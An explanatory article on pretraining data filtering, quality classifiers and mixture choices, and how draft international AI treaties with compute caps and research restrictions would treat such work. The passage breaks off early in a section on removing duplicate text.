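# Pretraining data filtering and mixture optimization as restricted AI research

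## What data curation is and what draft agreements say about it

Data curation is choosing, cleaning, deduplicating and weighting existing text before a developer trains a language model on it. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get most of their knowledge from very large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. The web has encyclopedia articles and lecture notes, but also a great deal of text that is not worth training on, such as spam, cookie notices, auto-generated product listings and duplicate press releases. A developer who selects text well gets a better model for the same money.

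Data curation appears in draft international treaties on AI. Several groups have proposed to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI with a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used in a training run or on the hardware an actor may hold. If better training text lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation, AI could keep improving under the cap. The agreement may then have to restrict data research as well, and someone would have to decide which work the restriction covers.

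### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model is run over a huge corpus. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of skill at code and arithmetic, because all of these help it predict text. Later and usually smaller stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions.

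The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the average surprise per token. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39; at one half the loss is 0.69. Lower is better, but only on the same text. A developer who throws out everything except nursery rhymes will see a very low loss and own a useless model. So anyone who compares two corpora has to measure both models' loss on some third body of text, or turn to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (school science exams, programming problems) with a rule for scoring the answers.

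Engineers give the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A good approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens therefore takes about 10^22 FLOP. If the model and the corpus are each ten times larger, training takes a hundred times as much compute, about 10^24 FLOP. Both totals recur in the draft agreements.

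### From web pages to a training corpus

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores web pages much as a browser receives them. The text of a bread recipe, for example, may be a small fraction of the code for its page.

The first step is text extraction, in which a program removes the page's code, menu, advertisements and links to other recipes, and keeps what looks like the main text. Later steps cannot repair its mistakes. An extractor that drops tables may lose the list of ingredients, and one tuned for news articles can mangle formulas and program code.

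The next step is rule-based cleaning, in which simple tests discard pages that are in the wrong language, have too few words or too many symbols, repeat the same line many times, or come from blocked addresses. Because these tests don't measure meaning, they pass dull pages as readily as brilliant ones and may reject a poem for having very short lines.

The same recipe may appear on forty websites, word for word or with a new title. Deduplication removes identical and nearly identical text, usually by comparing compact fingerprints, because comparing every pair of pages in full would take too long.

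The remaining text is readable and mostly mediocre. Many developers then apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and keep only the highest-scoring text. The share of text kept is the keep rate. Whoever picks the classifier's training examples decides what counts as "good". If the examples are textbook prose, the filter will probably remove the bread recipe and keep a page on the chemistry of yeast.

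The last step is mixing, in which the developer combines the filtered web text with other sources, such as program code, scientific papers and books, and sets the data mixture, the proportions in which training draws on each. Testing many mixtures on a full-size model would cost too much, so developers often use small, cheaper proxy models to predict which data will suit the large one.

The order varies between developers, and some steps run more than once. Most steps remove text, and the fractions they keep multiply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that extraction yields 20 trillion tokens, the rules keep half, deduplication keeps 40 per cent of that, and the classifier keeps a tenth of the remainder. The developer has 400 billion tokens left. A model with 70 billion parameters and a budget of 10^24 FLOP would train on 2.4 trillion tokens, so it would make six full passes, or epochs,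 through this corpus. Strict filtering raises the quality of the text but leaves less of it, and a model learns less and less from text it has already seen several times.

### What a better corpus is worth

To compare data work with a compute cap, one needs to express it in units of compute. The compute-equivalent gain does this. It is the factor by which a developer could cut training compute and still reach the same performance:

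gain = compute needed with the old data ÷ compute needed with the new data

Suppose a model trained on an unfiltered corpus needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP to answer 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly, while a model of the same design trained on a filtered corpus needs 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of 2. If two developers, one with each corpus, are under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the one with the filtered corpus may lawfully build a model that the other would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP to match, twice the limit.

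The example assumes that the factor of 2 holds in larger runs and on other benchmarks, but it may not hold for either. The size of a measured gain also depends on how poor the old corpus was.

### Why a cap on compute leaves a gap

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names three main drivers of AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. If an agreement controls only compute, developers can still advance through the other two. Data curation involves both. It produces data, but researchers discover and publish the methods for doing it, such as filters, matching procedures and formulas for mixture proportions. The draft agreements therefore list it among methods.

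A cap on training compute becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, it would take a little over four years before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves at the start. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take about thirteen or fourteen months. Such a wide range is hard to plan around, and both works give rates for overall efficiency without separating the contribution of better data.

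Regulators could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. Barnett points out that training runs of concern would eventually fit on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors, and that governance through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett concludes that governments would likely need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but leaves their exact scope open.

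*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival powers, finds a related time limit. As the stock of compute grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can be supported only through month 18.9. The limit in the model depends on compute, but a secret project with a better corpus would also shorten it, because a compute-equivalent gain of 2 is worth about as much for training as twice the chips.

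### The drafts and their thresholds

No such agreement is in force; there are only drafts by researchers and campaigners. When the American and Chinese leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Neither step limits anyone's training runs or research.

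An early draft agreement, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets an initial ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in AI technique that cuts the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. Because the definition includes savings in data, it would cover a filter that lets a model learn as much from a tenth of the text, even if the filter saved no compute. No article restricts such improvements, but the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling and could lower it as methods improved.

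Two drafts from 2025 go further and restrict the research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current techniques. The book-site treaty's drafters call it illustrative, disclaim any expertise in international law and describe its numbers as best guesses. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley then published their agreement in November 2025. It shares much of the book-site treaty's structure and many of its sentences, so differences in wording stand out.

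The training thresholds are the same in both. A developer may not carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance and accept monitoring, and below 10^22 no oversight applies. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. These limits are strict for such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a compute figure, and the outright bans in those four start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

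A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, and both drafts count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the ceiling covers a good deal of data work. Someone who continued pretraining an existing open model with 70 billion parameters on well-chosen web text would reach the ceiling after about 240 billion tokens, which is few enough that the choice of tokens matters a great deal.

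Under the MIRI agreement, the report on a monitored run must include all the training data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts. The book-site treaty requires supervised access to the data, and if the international agency does not reply within thirty days, that counts as approval.

### Two wordings, two burdens of proof

Article II of the book-site treaty defines the "methods used to create frontier models" with a list that includes data curation, model architectures and training algorithms. Frontier models are those among the most capable of their time. Data generation, the production of new training text, is listed separately, so work that could count as either curation or generation is still covered. Article VIII restricts any improvement to these methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development,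 deployment, or use", with no minimum size and no exemption for research on narrow applications. The treaty allows carve-outs for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, but those apply to training runs, not research.

Under this wording, a judge has to establish only that a gain exists, which is a low bar but not a trivial one. Two training runs on the same corpus can differ slightly by chance, so a gain of one per cent may be noise. The judge also needs a baseline, and the treaty does not name one. A new filter might produce a better corpus than any public one and still be worse than what a large company already uses in private, so it would be an improvement for everyone except that company. The text also refers to improvements to methods. A developer who runs a well-known filter over a fresh copy of the web gets a better corpus without creating a new method, and could argue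 with some justification that the article does not apply.

Scher and colleagues wrote a narrower rule, Article VIII, which covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI only where these would "significantly increase" a model's abilities in the direction of superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to build one. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Applying this rule requires judging how large and how general a gain is, which is much harder than judging whether there is one.

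The text gives no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "dramatically", but the paper does offer some yardsticks. It treats the threefold yearly trend as a danger to the agreement, and it cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was alone worth a factor of 7.2. A filter with a gain of 1.1 is far below both. But twelve such filters, each building on the last, would multiply to about 3.1, a full year of progress at the historical rate, even though no single one would look dramatic. The text does not settle whether a judge should weigh each result separately or the combined gain.

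The MIRI text is also ambiguous about data, because Article II keeps the definition that includes "data curation" but Article VIII never uses the defined term. A developer could claim that a filter which finishes its work before training begins is not a "method for training". The claim looks weak, since the definition counts data curation among the methods of AI development, but the draft would be clearer if the two articles matched. The explanatory notes support a broader reading. In them, Scher and colleagues write that the ban has to reach any research with a chance of raising AI capabilities or making training more efficient. A judge who followed the notes would give little weight to the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and would arrive at a rule close to the book-site treaty's.

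Four invented cases show how far apart the two wordings are when one takes the articles at their word.

| Data work | Book-site treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that removes cookie notices, with a gain of 1.02 on many benchmarks | Restricted, if the 2 per cent is more than noise | Not restricted; nobody would call it dramatic |
| A quality classifier with a gain of 3 on many benchmarks | Restricted | Probably restricted, but the judge must decide that threefold is dramatic |
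| A filter that raises scores on one mathematics benchmark and nothing else | Restricted, if a higher score on one test is an improved capability | Depends on whether the test reflects a general ability |
| A cleaned corpus of X-ray reports for a diagnostic tool | Restricted, if the cleaning method would also improve frontier models | Permitted, unless general ability rises too |

The book-site treaty is easier to apply, but it covers nearly all data curation, even the removal of cookie notices. The MIRI agreement leaves most routine work unrestricted, but applying it requires two measurements that its text does not define. Which is better depends on how well anyone can make those measurements and how much the restrictions would hinder legitimate research.

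Article IV of the MIRI agreement can still restrict a method whose gain is too small for Article VIII to cover. It limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the agreement's technical body maintains. The book-site treaty has no such list. If inspectors treat filters as techniques, researchers could lawfully invent a filter with a modest gain and try it on small models, but nobody could use it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on more than about 240 billion tokens until the technical body added it to the list.

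### Controlled and prohibited research

In both drafts, an international office called the Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but the state where it happens must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Prohibited research, which the book-site treaty calls "banned", must stop, and each state must prevent it within its borders. The two MIRI papers use the term "restricted research" differently, because Scher applies it only to the prohibited class.

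A team whose data filter falls in the controlled class could continue its experiments under supervision. If the division moved the filter to the prohibited class, the restrictions would extend well beyond the team, because states may not assist, encourage or share prohibited research in any form. Both drafts explicitly include funding, hosting, teaching and publishing the research in this ban. A university course that taught the method or a public repository that contained its code would then be a breach.

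Neither draft assigns data curation to one class or the other. The Research Controls division would classify it, answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, and revise them as circumstances change. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may change the boundary of restricted research immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it.

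## Filtering web text with quality classifiers

A Research Controls division would probably have to rule on quality classifiers early. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2024) attributes the benchmark results of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, the two leading open corpora of 2024, mostly to model-based filters. The classifiers are far smaller than the language models trained on the text they select, and much of the code is public. A filter's quality depends mainly on which documents the developer chooses as examples of good text and how much text the filter keeps.

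### The procedure

1. The developer chooses positive examples, documents that stand for good text. They may come from a trusted source such as Wikipedia.
2. The developer chooses negatives, usually a random sample of the corpus that needs filtering. A few of those pages will be excellent and get the wrong label, but they are rare enough to do little harm.
3. Software turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fits a small classifier that separates positives from negatives. A common choice is logistic regression, score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b)), where v is the embedding and the fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. The score lies between 0 and 1.
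4. The classifier scores every document in the corpus.
5. The developer sets a keep rate and discards everything that scores below the cut.
6. The developer trains small test models that differ only in their data, some on the filtered text and some on the unfiltered, and compares their benchmark scores.
7. If the result disappoints, the developer changes the positives, the classifier or the keep rate and tries again.

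In a common variant, a large language model grades a sample of web pages, and the small classifier learns to predict the grades. Pages with low grades serve as the negative examples.

A published quality classifier comes after many small experiments, and most of the computing goes into the test models for them. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) report using about 80,000 H100 hours on more than 70 test models and 6,000 on scoring the whole corpus. Most of those models compared extraction methods, deduplication and simple rules, but the figures still give a rough idea of how the computing is divided.

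Developers used such filters long before 2024. OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a classifier whose positive examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Meta used Wikipedia for the first Llama. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites Gao's 2021 finding that aggressive filtering can make a model worse on a wide range of tasks, because the positive examples poorly represent what the model needs. The survey found no well-established filtering strategy. Two projects then tried different positive examples.

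### FineWeb-Edu and the graded page

FineWeb is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, extracted from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu is the subset that a classifier scored as educational.

Penedo and colleagues got training examples for the classifier by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages on an additive scale from 0 to 5. A page gets one point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second if it addresses education more directly but in a superficial or disorganised way. It gets a third if it is coherent and introduces concepts from a school curriculum, a fourth if it reads like a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises, and a fifth if it is outstanding teaching material free of complex content. The team aimed the instructions at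 school level to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

The team then took an existing encoder, a model that turns a passage into an embedding v, and kept its parameters fixed. They fitted a linear regression on the embeddings, predicted rating = w·v + b, using 410,000 of the ratings, and tested it on the other 50,000. With a cutoff of 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82 per cent, a measure that accounts for both pages wrongly kept and pages wrongly discarded. The team scored the classifier against Llama's ratings, so the figure measures agreement with another model, not whether the pages help in training.

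Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more came to 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the total. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the score rose from 33 to 37 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the margin over guessing rose from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best open corpus on that test needed about 300 billion.

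The filter also made some things worse. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity on text from many sources. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Program code from GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
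| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

Research papers became easier to predict even though the rating instructions were meant not to favour them, presumably because school-level explanations resemble papers more than most web text does. Business, entertainment and travel pages became scarcer in the corpus. Filtering clearly improved results on MMLU and ARC but worsened them on everyday writing.

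### DCLM and the choice of positives

DataComp-LM (DCLM) began in 2024 as a public contest in data curation. The organisers fixed the training code, the tests and a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, so entrants in the main track could change only how they selected data from the pool. Entrants train models at several set sizes, from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters, and the full evaluation has 53 tasks. A smaller set of 22 tasks, called CORE, gives more stable scores for small models and is scaled so that random guessing scores zero.

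The organisers built their own baseline corpus and compared seven ways of filtering it. One ranked pages by how likely other pages were to link to them, as a search engine might. Another removed pages with similar content. Several used language models, either asking a model whether a page was helpful or keeping the pages that a model found easy to predict. Another applied a linear classifier to neural embeddings, much like FineWeb-Edu's. The best results came from fastText, a simple program from 2016 that represents a document as the average of learned vectors for its words and short word sequences, then applies a linear classifier to that average. It captures very little word order and cannot analyse a document's argument.

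The organisers then varied the positive examples. They trained each version of the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive, and drew the negatives from a cleaned web corpus. One unusual set of positives combined OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, with well-rated posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters trained on about 140 billion tokens.

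| Positives | Keep rate | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

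Every row uses the same software. Replacing Wikipedia with OpenHermes and ELI5 added 5.3 points on CORE, so the gain in capabilities came from a list of example documents, which a restriction covering only algorithms or code would miss. The MMLU scores deserve less weight because guessing gives 25. The difference between keeping 10 and 15 per cent is also uncertain. Keeping 10 per cent scores higher on CORE but slightly lower on the full set of tasks, and the organisers acknowledge that they could not explore how much results vary between training runs.

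The winning filter, set to keep 10 per cent of documents, produced the DCLM baseline corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion of those tokens scored 50.8 on MMLU, against 37.3 for an equivalent model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora also differ in extraction and deduplication, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. The organisers' final model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 63.7, close to the 66.2 of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion. This comparison is even weaker evidence of the filter's own effect, since the final training mix included program code and a large amount of mathematics. Dividing one token count by the other is not enough to estimate a compute-equivalent gain from such results.

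Each run in the table used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the longest FineWeb-Edu test used about 3.6 × 10^21. Both are below the drafts' reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so researchers would not have had to report any of the runs in the comparisons that led to the two best-known filters of 2024.

### Newer corpora

Su and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, argued that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both discard too much text. The two classifiers also disagree, and each selects only around a tenth of a broader pool of high-quality text. They therefore combined three classifiers: two trained by FineWeb-Edu's method, with ratings from two other large models, and the DCLM classifier. Each classifier sorted all documents into twenty equal bands by quality, and a document's final band was the highest of its three. A clear explanation that doesn't resemble school material can then survive if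 the DCLM classifier ranks it highly.

They tested how useful each of the twenty bands was for training. For each band, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed 70 per cent of its training, continued training it on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that band, and measured its performance on nine tasks. They then used the results to group the bands into five levels of usefulness. They also stopped applying the usual rule-based filters to high-scoring text, because those filters had been removing 18 per cent of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly.

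The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model wrote 1.9 trillion by rephrasing web pages. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens each, the one trained on a high-quality subset of the corpus scored 59.0 on MMLU, compared with 53.4 for the one trained on DCLM and 42.9 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Nearly half of that subset is rephrased text, so the lead over DCLM combines the effects of curation and data generation, which the book-site treaty lists separately.

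Ultra-FineWeb (2025) focuses on choosing the classifier's positive examples. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models by the same group, assumes that text which improves a model in training will also make good positive examples. The group gathered candidates from sources including highly rated web pages, OpenHermes, ELI5 and synthetic textbooks, and refined the classifier over repeated rounds. It chose fastText because scoring with a larger model takes far more compute. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another corpus made by further filtering FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

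The method is also easy to reproduce elsewhere. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) repeated the FineWeb-Edu method at a university in Bucharest. They labelled 100 texts by hand, used the labels to choose an open model, and had it grade more than a million Romanian pages. A small classifier then selected 6.4 billion tokens. An existing Llama model further trained on those tokens did better on Romanian versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) than one further trained on unfiltered text.

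### How much to keep

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents of equal length, 200 good and 800 poor, and the developer can train on at most 400 documents' worth of text. The classifier is decent but makes mistakes. The figures here are invented.

| Keep rate | Documents kept | Good ones among them | Share that is good | Good ones lost | Passes through the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 46 | 92% | 154 | 8 |
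| 10% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 115 | 4 |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 60 | 2 |
| 40% | 400 | 180 | 45% | 20 | 1 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |

When the filter keeps 5 per cent, nearly all of the remaining text is good, but the model trains on each document eight times and three quarters of the good text is discarded. Su and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns from repetition after about four passes. At 40 per cent nothing repeats, but more than half the training text is poor. The best choice is probably 10 or 20 per cent, depending on how much harm poor text does compared with repetition.

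Quality falls faster near the cut than the averages suggest. Moving from 10 to 20 per cent adds 100 documents, of which 55 are good. Moving from 20 to 40 per cent adds another 200, of which only 40 are good, no better than picking at random from the whole corpus. The best cut also depends on the training budget. With ten times the budget, the 10 per cent corpus would need forty passes, so a filter tuned on small models may be too strict for a large one.

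FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a classifier score threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. In Penedo and colleagues' tests on 28 billion tokens, the threshold of 3 gave the best average. Su and colleagues later compared the two versions in much longer runs and found the same average, 53.2, over ten tasks. The stricter threshold-3 version did better on ARC's harder questions (48.0 against 44.7) and worse on HellaSwag (70.7 against 75.4). Repetition may explain part of this, because Su and colleagues estimate that the stricter version has only 0.2 trillion tokens without near-duplicates, and each of their runs drew about 0.73 trillion tokens from the corpus being tested.

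### What it costs to score a corpus

Running a model once over a text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. (Training takes six because the software must also work out how to adjust each parameter.) FineWeb-Edu's encoder has 110 million parameters, so scoring all of FineWeb would take

2 × 1.1 × 10^8 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is an upper estimate because the encoder accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, about a page of print, and may read only the start of each document, in which case the rest requires no compute. The 6,000 chip-hours that Penedo and colleagues report are roughly consistent with the estimate. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 6,000 hours at full speed would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, but small models seldom use more than a fraction of a chip's capacity.

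Filtering with the small classifier takes about a third of one per cent of the compute for a training run at the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The half-million-dollar set of 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues use as a benchmark would finish the job in about sixteen days. Developers need the small classifier because rating every page with Llama-3-70B would have taken around 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the ceiling. Rating only the sample of 460,000 pages, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

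Scoring with fastText takes even less compute, perhaps a few hundred operations per word, compared with 220 million per token for the encoder. It runs on ordinary processors without AI chips, and most of the time is spent reading files from disk.

### Why filtered text can beat the text it imitates

Developers usually justify these filters by saying they don't have enough of the best text to train on, so they look for web pages that resemble it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* and found it mostly wrong. Their study, from Apple and the University of Oxford, first appeared in October 2025.

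The team filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They used five collections in turn as the positive examples, which they call the high-quality set: OpenOrca (instructions with answers), DCLM's combination of OpenHermes and ELI5, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages called KnowledgePile, a set of mathematical web pages, and the questions from ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC test. For each collection, they fitted a logistic regression, used it to keep various fractions of the web text, and trained models with 350 million parameters. They always kept enough text to train a model without repetition, so the results reflect what the filter selected rather than the effect of repeated text.

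As developers would expect, models generally scored higher on ARC-Easy as the filter became stricter, although scores dipped at the strictest settings with the mathematical positives. The team also measured each model's loss on the high-quality set. As the filter tightened, this loss fell at first and then rose again, except where ARC-Easy supplied the positives. If filtering selected text that resembles the high-quality set, the loss should have kept falling. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the positives, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the high-quality text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

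Nait Saada and colleagues trace this to what a classifier computes. An ideal one gives document x the score

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how likely such a document is in the high-quality set and p_web(x) how likely it is in the raw web text. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. To score well, a document has to be common in the high-quality set and also rare on the web. An invented example with three kinds of page shows the consequence.

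| Kind of page | Share of high-quality set | Share of web text | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary prose | 75% | 49% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Spam and fragments | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A keep rate of 50 per cent removes the spam and leaves text that is nearly all ordinary prose. This text is closer to the high-quality set than the raw web was, so the loss on that set falls. A keep rate of 1 per cent leaves only worked explanations. In effect, the classifier then filters the high-quality set too, dropping the part that looks like the rest of the web. The model trains on no ordinary prose, which makes up three quarters of the high-quality set, so its loss on the whole set rises. Its test scores may still improve, because exam questions resemble worked explanations more than ordinary prose.

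The team checked this by sorting KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the best-scoring part and climbed steeply on the worst-scoring part. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, but the same amount of training on the whole collection did not. The team also tried importance sampling, which selects web text to match the actual proportions of the high-quality set. Models trained on text selected to match OpenOrca predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the test.

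Text selected by a quality classifier can be better training data than the classifier's own positive examples, at least when a classifier also selected those examples. To get a high-quality set large enough to train on, the team filtered the web with OpenOrca and kept the top 20 per cent. A model trained on this set reached 50.1 per cent accuracy. The team then used the set as positives for a second classifier, kept the top 1 per cent of the web, and trained an equivalent model on that, which reached 53.8 per cent. The experiment is weaker evidence about hand-picked text such as textbooks, because the "high-quality" set was itself a fifth of the web, and part of the 3.7-point gain may come from stricter filtering.

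Nait Saada and colleagues also doubt that the score measures quality in any general sense. They propose testing whether data are clean by checking whether a model trained on them predicts dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. With perfect training this would be impossible, but real training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. When the team made dirty data by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the test mostly gave the expected order. Bands of classifier scores showed no such order, and text from the middle of the range did better than either the bottom 30 per cent or the top 5 per cent. The team advises using these filters to remove bad text, not to select a tiny top-scoring fraction. Most of the experiments used very small models and one easy science benchmark, so the account of the mechanism is better supported than any particular keep rate.

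Classifiers also respond to features that have little to do with content, such as length and style. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier learned to favour short documents. Removing the shortest OpenOrca texts did not fix this, but choosing shorter negative examples to match did. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that classifiers favour Wikipedia's style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in that style, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that NVIDIA built the same way. Average scores rose with all three classifiers, and with FineWeb-Edu's they rose in all 26 subject areas. At the usual threshold, the rewriting moved between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages from rejected to accepted, depending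 on the classifier.

Some of that rise is legitimate, since the original rating scale includes points for coherent writing and a rewrite may well be more coherent. But the ratings behind the classifier seem too high. When students graded 100 pages by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked pages on which the rewriting had made a large difference, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

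### What a reviewer should ask to see

The reviewer should first read the classifier's positive training examples themselves, rather than a description of them. Medical reports would suggest a narrow purpose, and a large set of general questions with good answers would suggest a broad one, whatever the developer calls the project. The reviewer should also see the negatives, because a mismatch between the two sets can teach the classifier something irrelevant, as OpenOrca's short texts did. A random sample of a few hundred kept and rejected pages near the filter's cutoff would give a better idea of what the filter does than its accuracy figure.

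The developer should give the keep rate as both a percentage and a token count, state how many of the tokens are unique, and report scores at neighbouring keep rates. A gain that appears at 10 per cent but not at 8 or 12 is probably noise.

The reviewer also needs every variant the developer tried, with its scores. Penedo and colleagues set a good example with their rule-based filters, listing sixteen candidates whose average test scores range from 42.0 to 42.9 per cent. These scores are so close that chance may partly determine which rule ranks first. Someone who saw only the top rule could not know this. They would also not learn which approaches the team had already ruled out, and that knowledge is useful to anyone building a better filter.

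Finally, the developer should name the tests used to make each choice. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb-Edu's cutoff by weighing knowledge tests against HellaSwag, and Su and colleagues sorted their bands by results on nine tasks. Higher scores on tests that helped to pick the filter are weaker evidence of a general gain than higher scores on a held-out benchmark. If the developer has no held-out results, the reviewer can produce them by training a pair of test models like those Penedo and colleagues used. Each has 1.71 billion parameters and trains on 28 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the drafts' reporting threshold.

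## Removing duplicate text

Crawlers return to the same pages for years and websites copy one another, so much of a raw web corpus is repeated text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus of 38.7 billion web documents after rule-based cleaning. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last step cut repeated passages from the remaining documents, removing another 14 per cent of the text.

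### Exact copies and repeated passages

To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. A hash is a short number that is always the same for the same text. This is fast, but changing a single comma changes the hash, so the method misses near-copies.

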